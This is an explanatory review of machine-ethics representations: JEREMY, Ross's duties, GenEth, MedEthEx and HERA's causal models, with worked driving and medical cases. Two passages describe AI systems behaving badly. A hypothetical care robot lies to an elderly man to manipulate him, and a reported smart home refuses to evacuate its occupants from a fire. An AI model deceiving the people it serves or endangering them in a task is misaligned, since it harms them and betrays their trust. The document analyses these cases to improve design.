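# Machine-readable representations of ethical dilemmas: features, duties and preference orderings over actions

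## What a machine needs in order to compare actions morally

Researchers in machine ethics try to build machines that can work out which of several actions is ethically best. Some of them study how to represent a moral dilemma so that a program can take in the available actions and judge which is better. They draw ethical considerations from moral philosophy, the idea of an ordering from the logic of preference, and caution about numbers from the theory of measurement.

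When a competent adult patient refuses a recommended treatment, the clinician must decide whether to accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, built a program around this dilemma, partly because biomedical ethicists agree with one another more than ethicists in other applied fields do. The patient has a claim to decide what happens to his own body. But the refusal may be less than fully his own decision if it rests on a false rumour, fear or lack of money, and the treatment might spare him serious harm.

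To compare actions morally, a program first needs a list of options. Choosing that list is already a moral choice, because the program can never recommend an option its designer left out. In this dilemma, a list with only the two obvious options, "accept" and "try again", would rule out waiting a day. The program also needs the considerations that bear on each option, which here are harm, benefit and respect for the patient's autonomy, and a record of how far each option satisfies or violates them, usually as a short list of numbers. Finally, it needs a rule for comparing two options based on their records. Anderson and colleagues write that comparison as supersedes(Action1, Action2), which is true when the first action is ethically preferable to the second.

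### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

Many machines behave acceptably without any of this. A cash machine gives out the right amount of money and limits daily withdrawals, and an aircraft alarm sounds when the ground is close. Moor (2009), in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, calls such devices implicit ethical agents because their designers built safety or security into the hardware or code. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process ethical information about a variety of situations, and can work out a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. A full ethical agent would also have the consciousness, intentionality and free will that people ordinarily attribute to one another. Moor's fourth kind, the ethical impact agent, is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, even a watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.

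Someone judging an implicit agent can inspect only its behaviour. An explicit representation also lets them read the considerations and the rule, find the step that led to a bad verdict, and change it. Moor thinks the justifications a robot gives are probably better evidence of its competence than a match with human decisions, because humans often disagree about ethics.

Being explicit does not make a machine good, though. Moor counts Isaac Asimov's fictional robots as explicit agents and points out that their First Law, which forbids them to let a human come to harm, might oblige them to roam the world looking for harm to prevent. He also allows that a neural network might acquire ethical knowledge through training, but it is much less clear what someone inspecting the network would read.

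### One scale: JEREMY

The simplest explicit representation puts every consideration on one scale. Anderson and colleagues began with a program of this kind, JEREMY, which implements hedonistic act utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one likely to produce the greatest net pleasure when everyone affected counts equally. For each action and each person affected, the user picks one of five levels of pleasure and one of three levels of likelihood. JEREMY codes the pleasure levels as 2 (very pleasurable), 1, 0, −1 and −2 (very displeasurable), and the likelihoods as 0.8 (very likely), 0.5 (somewhat likely) and 0.2 (not very likely). It then computes, for each action,

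net pleasure = Σ (pleasure code × likelihood code), summed over everyone affected.

The action with the highest total wins. If several actions share the highest total, the theory counts them as equally correct.

Suppose the patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, though it would almost certainly cure a probably fatal infection. The entries here are illustrative; only the codes are JEREMY's. If the clinician accepts the refusal, the patient very likely suffers badly (−2 × 0.8 = −1.6), and so does his wife (another −1.6), for a total of −3.2. If the clinician tries again to persuade him, the patient is somewhat likely to find it somewhat unpleasant (−1 × 0.5 = −0.5) and his wife is somewhat likely to feel somewhat relieved (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), for a total of 0. JEREMY therefore recommends trying again. Even if the patient found this as unpleasant as the codes allow,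 the total would be −1.1, still well above −3.2.

Anderson and colleagues hold that the clinician should accept the patient's decision because a competent adult's fully autonomous choice about his own body is binding, even when death is the likely result. JEREMY's users can enter that consideration only as someone's displeasure.

According to the paper, the program's underlying theory is consistent and complete, and a machine can do the sums strictly and impartially, whereas people tend to estimate. But most ethicists say the theory conflicts with intuition. In the paper's example, it could permit killing one unimportant person to save five important ones.

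### Several duties: Ross

The philosopher W. D. Ross used a numerical example to object to ranking actions on a single scale. In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross (1930) imagines that keeping a promise to A would produce 1,000 units of good for A, while another act would produce 1,001 units for B, who has been promised nothing. Anyone who simply maximises good must break the promise. Ross thinks only a much greater disparity would justify breaking it.

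Utilitarians reply that keeping promises strengthens general trust and breaking them weakens it, so the true totals are 1,000 + x for keeping the promise and 1,001 − y for breaking it, and keeping it is better. Ross answers by raising the immediate good of breaking the promise to 1,000 + x + y + z. Subtracting the lost trust, y, leaves 1,000 + x + z, which is z more than keeping the promise produces. However small z is, the utilitarian must still break the promise.

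A utilitarian can answer the objection by counting a broken promise as bad in itself, in addition to its effects, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls this a compelling response. This keeps the single total but includes several different kinds of thing in it. A programmer who takes this approach has to list those things and weigh them against each other, which is much of the work that Ross's theory demands.

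That theory rests on the notion of a prima facie duty: a duty that holds unless a weightier duty overrides it. Keeping a promise, for instance, would be a person's actual duty if the same act did not also have some other morally significant character, such as leaving an injured stranger without help. Ross lists seven such duties:

- fidelity: keeping promises, including the implicit promise not to tell lies;
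- reparation: making up for one's own earlier wrongs;
- gratitude: returning services that others have done;
- justice: preventing or upsetting a distribution of happiness that does not fit what people merit;
- beneficence: improving the condition of others in virtue, intelligence or pleasure;
- self-improvement: improving one's own virtue or intelligence;
- non-maleficence: not injuring others.

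Ross offered his list of duties "without claiming completeness or finality for it", and then reduced it to five by folding justice and self-improvement into beneficence. The list does not include respect for autonomy, which decides the antibiotic case. Anderson and colleagues took that duty from a later theory of biomedical ethics by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress. A designer who starts from Ross's list therefore still has to decide which duties a given dilemma involves.

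On Ross's account, an overridden duty does not disappear. Skelton (2024), in *Heterarchy and Hierarchy in Ross's Theories of the Right and the Good*, notes that a person who justifiably breaks a promise still has a duty to make it up to the promisee somehow. A program can report which duties its chosen action violates if it keeps a separate entry for each duty, but not if it stores only a total for each action.

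Ross holds that a person's actual duty is the act with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. He gives no method for calculating that balance, and a programmer would need one. He says that non-maleficence is more stringent than beneficence, and that promise-keeping normally comes before doing good. These statements don't amount to a ranking because, as Skelton stresses, any of the duties can outweigh the others in some circumstances. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend should break the promise if that is the only way to help the victims of an accident.

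Ross saw no general rules for comparing the stringency of duties. The course slides *Ross' Theory of Prima Facie Duties* reproduce a passage in which he borrows Aristotle's line that the decision rests with perception, and adds that this perception is highly fallible but the only guide we have. He compares it to judging a poem, where nobody deduces the beauty of the whole from its particular merits and defects.

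John Rawls complained in 1971 that a theory of this type is "but half a conception". Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that, without a procedure for settling conflicts, people can do whatever they feel like and declare the duty supporting their choice the most important one. They also say that the theory can be inconsistent, since one duty may make an action right while another makes it wrong. This second objection looks weak, because prima facie duties are supposed to conflict, and the theory would contradict itself only if it gave opposed verdicts about the *actual* duty.

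The charge of incompleteness is harder to answer, at least for a programmer, who needs something to replace the perception Ross relied on. Ross would presumably answer that the missing rule does not exist. But a rule might still match expert judgement within one narrow type of dilemma, and researchers can test whether it does. *Logic Programming and Machine Ethics* (Dyoub, Costantini and Lisi, 2020), a survey of the field, describes how the makers of JEREMY moved on to W.D., a program that follows several of Ross's duties. The same group then built a medical system that learns its rule from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases.

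### What counts as an ordering

Whatever replaces perception must produce comparisons between actions. Logicians call a set of such comparisons a preference relation. They use the term both for what someone wants and for what is better from an impersonal standpoint, since the two appear to follow the same logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) uses A ≽ B to mean that A is at least as good as B. Strict preference, A ≻ B, holds when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A. Indifference, A ∼ B, holds when both A ≽ B and B ≽ A. The examples below give the clinician a third option, referring the patient to a colleague.

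| Property | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | If A ≻ B, then not B ≻ A | If accepting is preferable to trying again, trying again is not preferable to accepting. |
| Completeness | For every pair, A ≽ B or B ≽ A | Of accepting and referring, one is better or the two are equally good. |
| Transitivity | If A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C | If accepting is at least as good as referring, and referring at least as good as trying again, accepting is at least as good as trying again. |

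JEREMY satisfies all three automatically, because it gives every action a number and numbers are already ordered. A rule that compares actions two at a time might not. It may rank each of two actions above the other, which breaks asymmetry, or it may produce a cycle in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A.

Preferences can form a cycle when different considerations decide different pairs. In the encyclopedia's example, a person chooses among three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue Christmas ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and in each comparison the other two colours seem equally attractive to her. Differences too small to notice can cause this. Nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, so in a long series where each cup has one more grain than the last, each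 cup seems as good as the next, yet the first and the thousandth clearly differ.

In the traditional argument against cyclic preferences, a stamp collector is willing to pay 10 cents for each swap around her cycle. After three swaps, she has her original stamp back and is 30 cents poorer. This argument depends on disputed assumptions about how she ranks combinations of stamps and money. Cyclic preferences create a simpler problem for an ethical adviser, because every option in the cycle loses to another and so the preference relation does not select an action.

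Completeness is easier to give up. Some gaps in a preference relation can be closed with more information or thought, and some could be closed in several ways. Others may never close. For example, a person may be unable to say whether the death of two acquaintances would be worse than the death of one friend. A program that favours neither action should ideally make clear why. If the two actions are equally good, the user can pick either. If the program cannot compare them, it should hand the decision back, as Anderson and colleagues propose for dilemmas on which ethicists have not reached agreement.

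### What the numbers mean

Programs of this kind store their considerations as numbers, and it is easy to read more into a number than anyone has measured. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, the psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946) classified scales by how far their numbers can be changed without making the scale unfit for its purpose. An ordinal scale, such as mineral hardness, gives only rank, so any new set of numbers that keeps the order will do equally well. An interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, also fixes the size of the steps, so only the unit and the zero point can be changed. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero as well, so only the unit can be changed.

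JEREMY's choice between actions can depend on the exact numbers it uses to code pleasure. Suppose that each of two actions affects one person. The first is somewhat likely to be very pleasurable (2 × 0.5 = 1.0) and the second is very likely to be somewhat pleasurable (1 × 0.8 = 0.8), so the first wins. If "very pleasurable" is coded as 1.5 instead of 2, the five levels keep their order, but the first action drops to 0.75 and the second wins. So if the codes are only ordinal, the original verdict depended on an arbitrary choice of numbers. An interval scale has the same problem, because it allows adding 1 to every pleasure code. The totals then become 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 and 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, and the second action wins. JEREMY's sums make sense only if its scale has a true zero and "very pleasurable" is twice as pleasurable as "somewhat pleasurable".

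Anderson and colleagues score how far an action satisfies or violates a duty from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. A rule that only checks which of two actions scores higher on a given duty gives the same result under any recoding that keeps the scores in order. Subtracting one action's score from the other's assumes an interval scale, because it treats the step from a serious violation to a lesser one as equal to the step from neutral to minimal satisfaction. Adding scores across duties also requires a rate at which a unit of prevented harm trades against a unit of respected autonomy.

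Stevens granted that arithmetic on ordinal codes often leads to fruitful results, and he did not want to outlaw it. He attributed the error in averages of such codes to the unequal size of the steps between them. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson later objected to using his categories to guide the design of statistical software, saying that this ignored the classical criticisms and decades of developments in data analysis. Their dispute with Stevens is about which statistics an analyst may use, so it does not affect the reversal in JEREMY's totals, which follows from arithmetic alone. Anyone given a moral scoring system can easily check for similar reversals by changing the codes while keeping their order, running the same dilemmas again, and seeing which verdicts change.

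## Choosing the features and turning them into duties

The program for patients who refuse treatment came with its duties already chosen. A later program, GenEth, starts with no duties and builds its list with an ethicist, case by case. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe the format that the two of them fill in together:

- A *feature* is a morally relevant aspect of an action, such as harm or respect for autonomy. GenEth stores it as an integer, which is positive if the action has the feature and negative if the action lacks it.
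- A *duty* requires the agent to minimise or maximise one feature. Its integer, the degree, says how far the action satisfies the duty (positive) or violates it (negative).
- An *action* is a list of degrees, one for each duty, in a fixed order. This list is the action vector.
- A *case* is a pair of actions with a verdict on which is preferable. GenEth subtracts the worse action's degrees from the better action's, duty by duty, and stores the differentials. Subtracting the other way round gives a negative case, a comparison that the program should learn to reject.
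- A *principle* takes two actions and returns true if the first is preferable. It consists of clauses, each of which sets lower bounds on the differentials. The principle holds if the pair of actions meets every bound in at least one clause.

When the program converts a feature into a duty, it keeps the feature's degree if the duty is to maximise the feature and negates it if the duty is to minimise the feature. An action with harm at 2 therefore scores −2 on the duty to minimise harm, and an action with harm at −1 scores +1. After this step, a higher number is better in every position of the vector. Negative degrees of harm need some interpretation, since an action cannot cause less than no harm. The natural reading is that 0 means the action has no bearing on harm and −2 means it prevents severe harm.

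### Six driving cases

Anderson and Anderson demonstrate the format with a car that must either take control or leave the driver in charge when the driver is speeding, leaving the lane or about to hit something. They use five features: prevention of collision, staying in lane, respect for driver autonomy, keeping within the speed limit, and prevention of imminent harm to persons. The duty is to maximise each one, so no signs change when the features become duties. A designer who instead called the last feature "imminent harm" and set a duty to minimise it would get the same action vectors.

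The vectors below list the duties in that order.

| Case | Take control | Leave driver in control | Preferable action | Differentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Object ahead; the driver moves into a clear lane | (1, −1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0) |
| 2. Driver weaves in and out of the lane; nothing ahead | (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) | (1, −1, 1, 0, 0) | Take | (0, 2, −2, 0, 0) |
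| 3. Driver speeds to take a passenger to hospital | (0, 0, −1, 1, −1) | (0, 0, 1, −1, 1) | Leave | (0, 0, 2, −2, 2) |
| 4. Hay bale ahead; driver, alone, starts to brake with a vehicle close behind | (−1, 0, −1, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 1, 0, −2) | Take | (1, 0, −2, 0, 4) |
| 5. Driver greatly exceeds the limit for no apparent reason | (0, 0, −1, 2, 0) | (0, 0, 1, −2, 0) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 4, 0) |
| 6. Person ahead; driver cannot change lanes and has not braked | (0, 0, −1, 0, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 0, −1) | Take | (0, 0, −2, 0, 2) |

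In case 3 the better action is to leave the driver alone, so we subtract the degrees for taking control. Collision and lane give 0 − 0 = 0. Autonomy gives 1 − (−1) = 2, the speed limit gives −1 − 1 = −2, and harm gives 1 − (−1) = 2. Leaving the driver alone is therefore better on autonomy and harm and worse on the speed limit.

In case 4, taking control is the better action. Its value minus the other action's is −1 − (−2) = 1 for collision, because both actions violate that duty but taking control violates it less. The difference is −1 − 1 = −2 for autonomy, 2 − (−2) = 4 for harm, and 0 for the other two duties.

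Some entries are surprising. In case 6 the car is about to hit a person, yet both actions score 0 on preventing a collision. Anderson and Anderson elsewhere describe collisions as damage to vehicles, which explains the 0, but the feature's name doesn't make this clear. Leaving the driver in control scores −1 on preventing harm in case 6 and −2 in the hay bale case, though most people would probably consider the pedestrian's danger at least as great. The verdicts are still right, because taking control does better on harm in both cases. But a rule that traded harm against other duties at a fixed rate would give saving the pedestrian half the weight of preventing the rear-end crash.

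Subtraction also discards information. A differential of 2 on preventing harm could mean that one action prevents severe harm and the other has no effect (2 − 0), or that one has no effect and the other causes severe harm (0 − (−2)). Anyone who thinks these two situations call for different verdicts has to keep the full action vectors.

### Inferring the direction of a duty

GenEth infers from the verdicts whether to maximise or minimise a feature. It infers a duty to maximise the feature if the preferable action has it or the other action lacks it, and a duty to minimise it if the preferable action lacks it or the other action has it. In case 1, leaving the driver alone is preferable and respects autonomy, while taking control does not, so the case meets both conditions for a duty to maximise respect for autonomy.

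The rule works less well when applied literally to the other features. Both actions in case 1 leave the lane, so the rule gives contradictory duties for staying in lane. In case 2 the preferable action overrides the driver, so the rule alone would give an ethicist who entered that case first a duty to *minimise* respect for autonomy. The rule can go wrong because a verdict identifies the action that is better overall, and that action can still be worse in some respects. GenEth shows the ethicist the duties for each case in a confirmation dialog, and a designer should treat that step as essential.

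A mistake about a duty's direction would be hard to correct later, because clauses can only set lower bounds on how well an action does on a duty. Raising an action's degree on a duty therefore never makes it lose a comparison it would otherwise have won. If the program had stored autonomy the wrong way round, greater respect for the driver could never improve an action's chances and might reduce them.

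### Contradictions as a prompt for new features

Two cases contradict each other when they have the same encoding but opposite verdicts. Suppose that in the driving cases the ethicist has so far named only autonomy and the speed limit, with degrees from −1 to 1. The driver rushing to hospital (case 3) and the driver speeding for no reason (case 5) then have the same encoding, with taking control as (−1, 1) and leaving the driver alone as (1, −1). But the ethicist wants the car to leave the first driver alone and take control from the second.

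Anderson and Anderson reason that if both verdicts are correct, the cases must differ in some way that the encoding does not capture. They may differ in kind, which calls for a new feature, or in amount, which calls for a wider range of degrees on an existing feature. Here the ethicist could remove the contradiction with either repair, and the published encoding includes both. It adds prevention of harm, on which leaving the hospital driver alone scores 1 and taking control scores −1, and it widens the speed scale so that the reckless driver scores −2.

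These repairs generalise differently. With the wider scale alone, the program would let the first driver off if they had been speeding less, and it might stop someone driving to hospital at very high speed. The program can detect that something is missing, but the ethicist has to work out what it is.

In the published example, the first two cases needed three features with degrees from −1 to 1. The third case added two more features, the speed limit and prevention of harm. The fourth widened the scales for collision and harm to between −2 and 2, so that their differentials could range from −4 to 4. Anderson and Anderson (2015) point out in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* that every action needs a degree for every duty. The ethicist therefore has to return to the earlier cases whenever a feature is added. Cases 1 and 2 got zeros for the two later features.

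Contradictions become a weaker check on the list of features as it grows. Five duties with degrees from −2 to 2 allow 9⁵ = 59,049 combinations of differentials, so two cases in a small set will rarely have the same combination. An ethicist can also remove any contradiction between two cases by inventing a feature that only one of them has. The absence of contradictions is therefore weak evidence that the features are right.

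### Where the list of duties comes from

A designer can start from a general moral theory such as Ross's, from a theory made for one profession, or from whatever a domain expert considers relevant. For their medical program, Anderson and colleagues used a professional theory, Beauchamp and Childress's, which has four duties: beneficence, non-maleficence, justice and respect for autonomy. They chose it because four duties were easier to handle than Ross's seven, one team member had a background in biomedical ethics, and health workers would probably have the information to judge whether a duty was involved and how strongly. They left out justice because it was not at issue in the dilemma. They expected legal, business and journalistic ethics each to need its own set of duties.

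GenEth takes the third route. Anderson and Anderson say they commit the program only to the format and leave the features and duties open to minimise bias. This removes the programmer's assumptions about what matters but not the ethicist's, though an explicit list makes those visible. They note that when two ethicists disagree about a case, the encoding can show whether the ethicists see different features, assign them different degrees or give the duties different weights.

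The driving list shows what a domain expert might add. Staying in lane and keeping to the speed limit are not on Ross's list, and they matter mostly because breaking them endangers people. In Ross's terms they are derived duties, which hold only when a more basic duty supports them. A list with both the traffic rule and the danger behind it may count one concern twice. But a car can measure its speed and lane position far more easily than the danger to people nearby, so a designer has a practical reason to keep the derived duties.

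### Scales that depend on the other option

Once the duties are settled, someone has to say what each degree means. The medical program, MedEthEx, has unusually explicit definitions.

| Degree | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Respect for autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Likely to cause severe harm that was preventable | The *other* action would probably have improved the patient's life significantly | Not used |
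| −1 | Likely to cause some preventable harm | The *other* action would probably have improved it somewhat | Trying again to change the patient's mind |
| 0 | Unlikely to cause or prevent harm | Neither action is likely to improve it | Not used |
| +1 | Likely to prevent some harm | This action will probably improve it somewhat | Following the patient's wishes while doubting that the decision is fully autonomous |
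| +2 | Likely to prevent severe harm | This action will probably improve it significantly | Following the patient's wishes in the belief that the decision is fully autonomous |

The autonomy scale omits 0 because this dilemma always involves autonomy, and it omits −2 because the dilemma never involves forcing treatment on anyone.

The beneficence scale is easy to misapply when reused, because its negative degrees describe what the other action would have achieved and so only make sense when there is exactly one other action. In one of the training cases, a patient has a large noncancerous growth on his face and refuses simple, safe surgery because depression has convinced him that being an outcast is his lot in life. Trying again to persuade him scores +2 on beneficence, and accepting his refusal scores −2.

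The scale no longer gives each action a single number if we add a third option, referring him to a counsellor, which would improve his life somewhat. Accepting still scores −2 compared with trying again, but it scores −1 compared with referring. Referring earns both +1, because it improves his life somewhat, and −2, because trying again would have improved it significantly.

A designer can avoid this by measuring every action against a fixed baseline, such as what would happen if the clinician did nothing more. Accepting would then score 0, referring +1 and trying again +2. But the differential between trying again and accepting would fall from 4 to 2, because the original scale counts the same benefit twice, once as a gain for one action and once as a loss for the other. Any thresholds learned on the old scale would have to be relearned. Measuring each action against its best alternative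 would also give it a single score, but adding an option could then change the scores of the others.

### Causing harm and allowing it

The non-maleficence scale measures only how much harm follows from an action, so it can't distinguish doing harm from allowing it. When the clinician accepts the religious patient's refusal of an antibiotic, MedEthEx scores the acceptance as −2, the degree for causing severe preventable harm, even though the infection kills the patient and the clinician only allows it to. A clinician who poisoned him would also score −2. Many people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. Many also think using harm as a means to an end is worse than causing it as a side effect, and the scale can't represent that distinction either.

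Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier met the same limit when they modelled the trolley cases in *How ethical frameworks answer to ethical dilemmas*. A runaway trolley is heading for five people. In one version a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one person, and in the other he can stop it by pushing a heavy man off a bridge into its path. Either way one person dies and five live. Their first model mapped an event and a state of the world to the resulting state. It could not distinguish an event that causes something from one that prevents something, so they added a separate relation for causes.

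HERA, a software library for robots whose name stands for "hybrid ethical reasoning agent", builds causes into the representation from the start. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, describe each dilemma with what they call a causal agency model. It lists the possible actions and consequences, the agent's intentions, and a utility for each action and consequence. It also gives each consequence an equation stating what makes it happen. For the trolley and the switch, the equations are

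one dies := throw switch

five die := not throw switch

The one death has utility −1 and the five deaths −5, and avoiding them is worth +1 and +5.

HERA can then test for causes. X is a "but-for" cause of Y if both happen and Y would not have happened without X. To check this, the program sets X to false, ignoring X's own equation, and recalculates everything that depends on X.

The test lets HERA apply the principle of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology. The principle permits an action with bad consequences if the action itself is good or neutral, the agent intends some good consequence and no bad one, the good outweighs the bad, and no bad consequence is a means to a good one. In the trolley case, HERA sets "one dies" to false while leaving the switch thrown. The five still survive, because their survival depends only on the switch. The death is therefore a side effect, and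 the principle permits throwing the switch.

Lindner and colleagues compare this with a care robot that lies to an elderly man, Mr Smith, telling him that it will go to the junkyard unless he exercises. The false belief motivates him to exercise, and exercise makes him healthy. The false belief has utility −1 and his health +5. When HERA sets the variable for the false belief to false, he is no longer motivated, doesn't exercise and isn't healthy. The bad consequence is therefore a means to the good one, so the principle forbids the lie.

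Throwing the switch and telling the lie each combine a −1 with a +5, for a total of 4. A program given only those two numbers would have to treat the actions alike, and HERA's utilitarian principle permits both.

The model also represents allowing harm. Lindner and colleagues treat refraining as an action with no direct consequences. The equation for the five deaths contains "not throw switch", not "refrain". If HERA sets "refrain" to false, the switch is still unthrown and the five still die, so refraining is not a cause of their deaths. If the modeller had written "five die := refrain" instead, the same test would make refraining a cause. With only two options, both equations predict the same deaths, so choosing between the equations is a moral decision.

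But-for causation has a known weakness when the outcome would have happened anyway. In another example from Lindner and colleagues, an overloaded boat will sink and drown everyone unless the crew throws the biggest person overboard. He dies either way, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, and double effect permits it. Lindner and colleagues accept this result and note that more elaborate definitions of causation exist. Their models also leave out the people affected. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) extends HERA with tests of whether an action treats a particular person as a means and as an end.

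A small choice in drawing the causal graph can have large effects. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) describes a smart home, controlled by a re-implementation of HERA, that refused to evacuate its occupants from a fire at night. The designers had given "lights on" a utility of −1 for the resources used and "people are safe" a utility of 10. People needed the lights on to see their way out, so the lights were a bad consequence serving as a means to a good one. The principle of double effect forbids this, so it ruled out the evacuation.

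The designers could not at first agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards making resource use a further consequence of the lights being on. It still counts as −1, but the escape no longer depends on it, so it becomes a side effect. They use this example to argue that a stakeholder signing off on a model is not enough, because many people would read the original equations and find nothing wrong.

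A GenEth user could instead add a feature called "uses harm as a means" and a duty to minimise it. The ethicist would then do the causal analysis and enter only the result. HERA does the analysis itself from a graph that others can check, but Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that people have to build the graph by hand.

### Features that change sides

Both programs assume that a feature always counts in the same direction. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy disagrees, and his holism about reasons holds that a consideration can count for an action in one case, against it in another, and not at all in a third. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* introduces the idea with an example from outside ethics. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who knows she has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things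 look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Her knowledge of the drug reverses what the red appearance supports, rather than outweighing it.

How a feature bears on the morality of an act can depend on context. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but it can count in favour when someone wants to protest against a law that interferes in private life. Wiping a torturer's brow is considerate, but that does not make it any better. Holists argue that if reasons for belief and ordinary reasons for action depend on context, anyone who says that moral reasons do not must explain why they are different.

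One possible explanation is that a feature matters in a case only if it would decide that case as the only relevant feature, and that this holds wherever the feature occurs. The encyclopedia entry objects that some features may be relevant only in combination with others. It compares the test to judging a footballer's contribution by asking how the match would have gone with no other players on the field.

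This is a serious objection to GenEth's format. Suppose two actions tie on every duty except that one comforts the torturer by wiping his brow. If the program's principle ranks the more beneficial action higher when all else is equal, as it should for ordinary patients, it must also rank wiping the torturer's brow higher. The differentials are the same for the torturer and the ordinary patient, so no principle can separate the two cases unless the encoding changes.

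The usual reply is to define the features more narrowly. "Benefit" could become "benefit to someone who is not using it to harm others", so the torturer's comfort would no longer count. MedEthEx already does something similar by scoring +2 for following a patient's wishes only if the patient's decision is fully autonomous.

Such descriptions tend to keep growing. A promise is a reason to act, unless the promised act is immoral, or someone extracted the promise under duress, and there is no obvious end to the list. Dancy also objects that the result is not really a reason. The promise counts in favour of keeping it, whereas the absence of duress only *enables* the promise to count. A program that merged the two would give a muddled explanation of its verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports the worry that reasons made of many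 facts seldom recur from one case to the next. This would be a practical problem for a program that learns from cases, because a verdict on one case can guide another only through features that they share.

The same entry describes a more promising response, which accepts holism but denies that it rules out principles. Reasons may change with context in regular ways that someone could write down. A program could keep "benefit" as a simple feature and use separate rules to set its degree, including a rule that sets it to 0 when the recipient is torturing someone. This keeps the conditions separate from the reasons, as Dancy wants, and GenEth's lower bounds still apply to the resulting degrees. However, someone has to find the conditions, and Dancy doubts that any list of them would be complete.

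Holism is less of a threat within one narrow type of dilemma. It holds that a feature can count for an action in one case and against it in another, but respect for autonomy could still count in favour of accepting the patient's refusal in every case MedEthEx will meet. The risk arises when a designer reuses a list of duties in a new domain. Before reusing a duty, the designer should look for a case in that domain where more of the corresponding feature would make an action worse.

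### Time and probability

Anderson and Anderson concede that ethical decisions involve more than features and duties, including time and probability. They call these "meta-features" because they affect a feature's value. For example, the amount of harm at stake is a value at a given moment, and it has some probability of being correct. On their account, meta-features belong in the part of the system that works out the degrees, and the principle uses only the resulting degrees.

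Combining likelihood and severity in a single integer keeps the principle short but loses information. A small chance of death and a near-certain bruise might both be scored −1, and no clause could then treat them differently. Anderson and colleagues had already merged a duty's intensity, its duration and the number of people affected into one degree. JEREMY was crude, but it kept likelihood as a separate number.

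Anderson and Anderson leave open one role for probability inside the principle, which is to give a clause a level of certainty, based perhaps on how large a majority of ethicists agreed on the cases it came from. That level would measure doubt about the verdict rather than about outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) builds doubt about outcomes into the representation. Each of its "moral considerations" includes a function that combines possible outcomes and their probabilities into one estimate of moral worth, so a designer can choose how each consideration handles risk.

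## Choosing the rule that combines the duties

Once every action has a degree on every duty, a program needs a rule that turns two actions' lists of degrees into a verdict. The rule could be a weighted sum, a set of clauses with lower bounds, a strict priority among the duties, or a set of hard constraints. MedEthEx, the program that handles cases where patients refuse treatment, learned from four cases. Anderson and colleagues published those cases, so they can serve as a small test of these rules.

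Cases 1 and 4 are the antibiotic and the facial growth. In case 2, a patient refuses a medicine because he has heard false rumours that it is unsafe. The medicine would only relieve some symptoms of a virus that has to run its course, so the clinician should accept his decision. In case 3, a patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, relatively free of pain. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer, so the clinician should try again. The table gives the preferable action's degrees minus the other action's.

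| Case | Preferable action | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic, refused on religious grounds | Accept | −4 | −4 | 3 |
| 2. Medicine for symptoms, refused because of rumours | Accept | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| 3. Chemotherapy, refused out of denial | Try again | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 4. Facial surgery, refused out of depression | Try again | 0 | 4 | −2 |

The dilemma has 18 possible cases. A patient's refusal may lead to no preventable harm, some harm or severe harm. The patient may lose no benefit, some benefit or a significant benefit, and the refusal may or may not be fully autonomous.

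A very cautious rule would prefer an action only if it did at least as well as the other on every duty and better on at least one. This produces a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked. Accepting always does better on autonomy, so the rule can rank the two actions only when the treatment would neither prevent harm nor bring any benefit. This is true in 2 of the 18 cases, and in the other 16 one duty has to outweigh another.

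### Weighted sums

A weighted sum gives each duty a fixed weight and prefers action x to action y when

Σ (weight of duty i × differential of x over y on duty i) > 0.

A weighted sum needs only one number per duty. Like JEREMY's totals, it can compare any two actions and can't produce a cycle of preferences. The weights also set a rate of exchange between duties. If non-maleficence weighs twice as much as beneficence, two units of benefit make up for one unit of harm. Several small advantages can together outweigh a large one.

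But no weights reproduce MedEthEx's four verdicts. Let n, b and a be the weights on non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The cases then require:

1. −4n − 4b + 3a > 0, so 3a > 4(n + b)
2. −2b + 2a > 0, so a > b
3. 2n + 2b − 2a > 0, so n + b > a
4. 4b − 2a > 0, so 2b > a

Cases 1 and 3 together give 3a > 4(n + b) > 4a, so a must be negative. Cases 2 and 4 give b < a < 2b, so b must be positive, and therefore a must be too. Adding two copies of case 1, two of case 2, four of case 3 and one of case 4 also shows the contradiction. The differentials cancel to (0, 0, 0), which makes the total score zero, but a sum of positive scores must be positive.

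Anderson and colleagues say that linear weights are not expressive enough to capture the relationships between the duties, and MedEthEx uses clauses instead. The survey by Dyoub and colleagues mistakenly describes the program as choosing the action with the greatest weighted sum.

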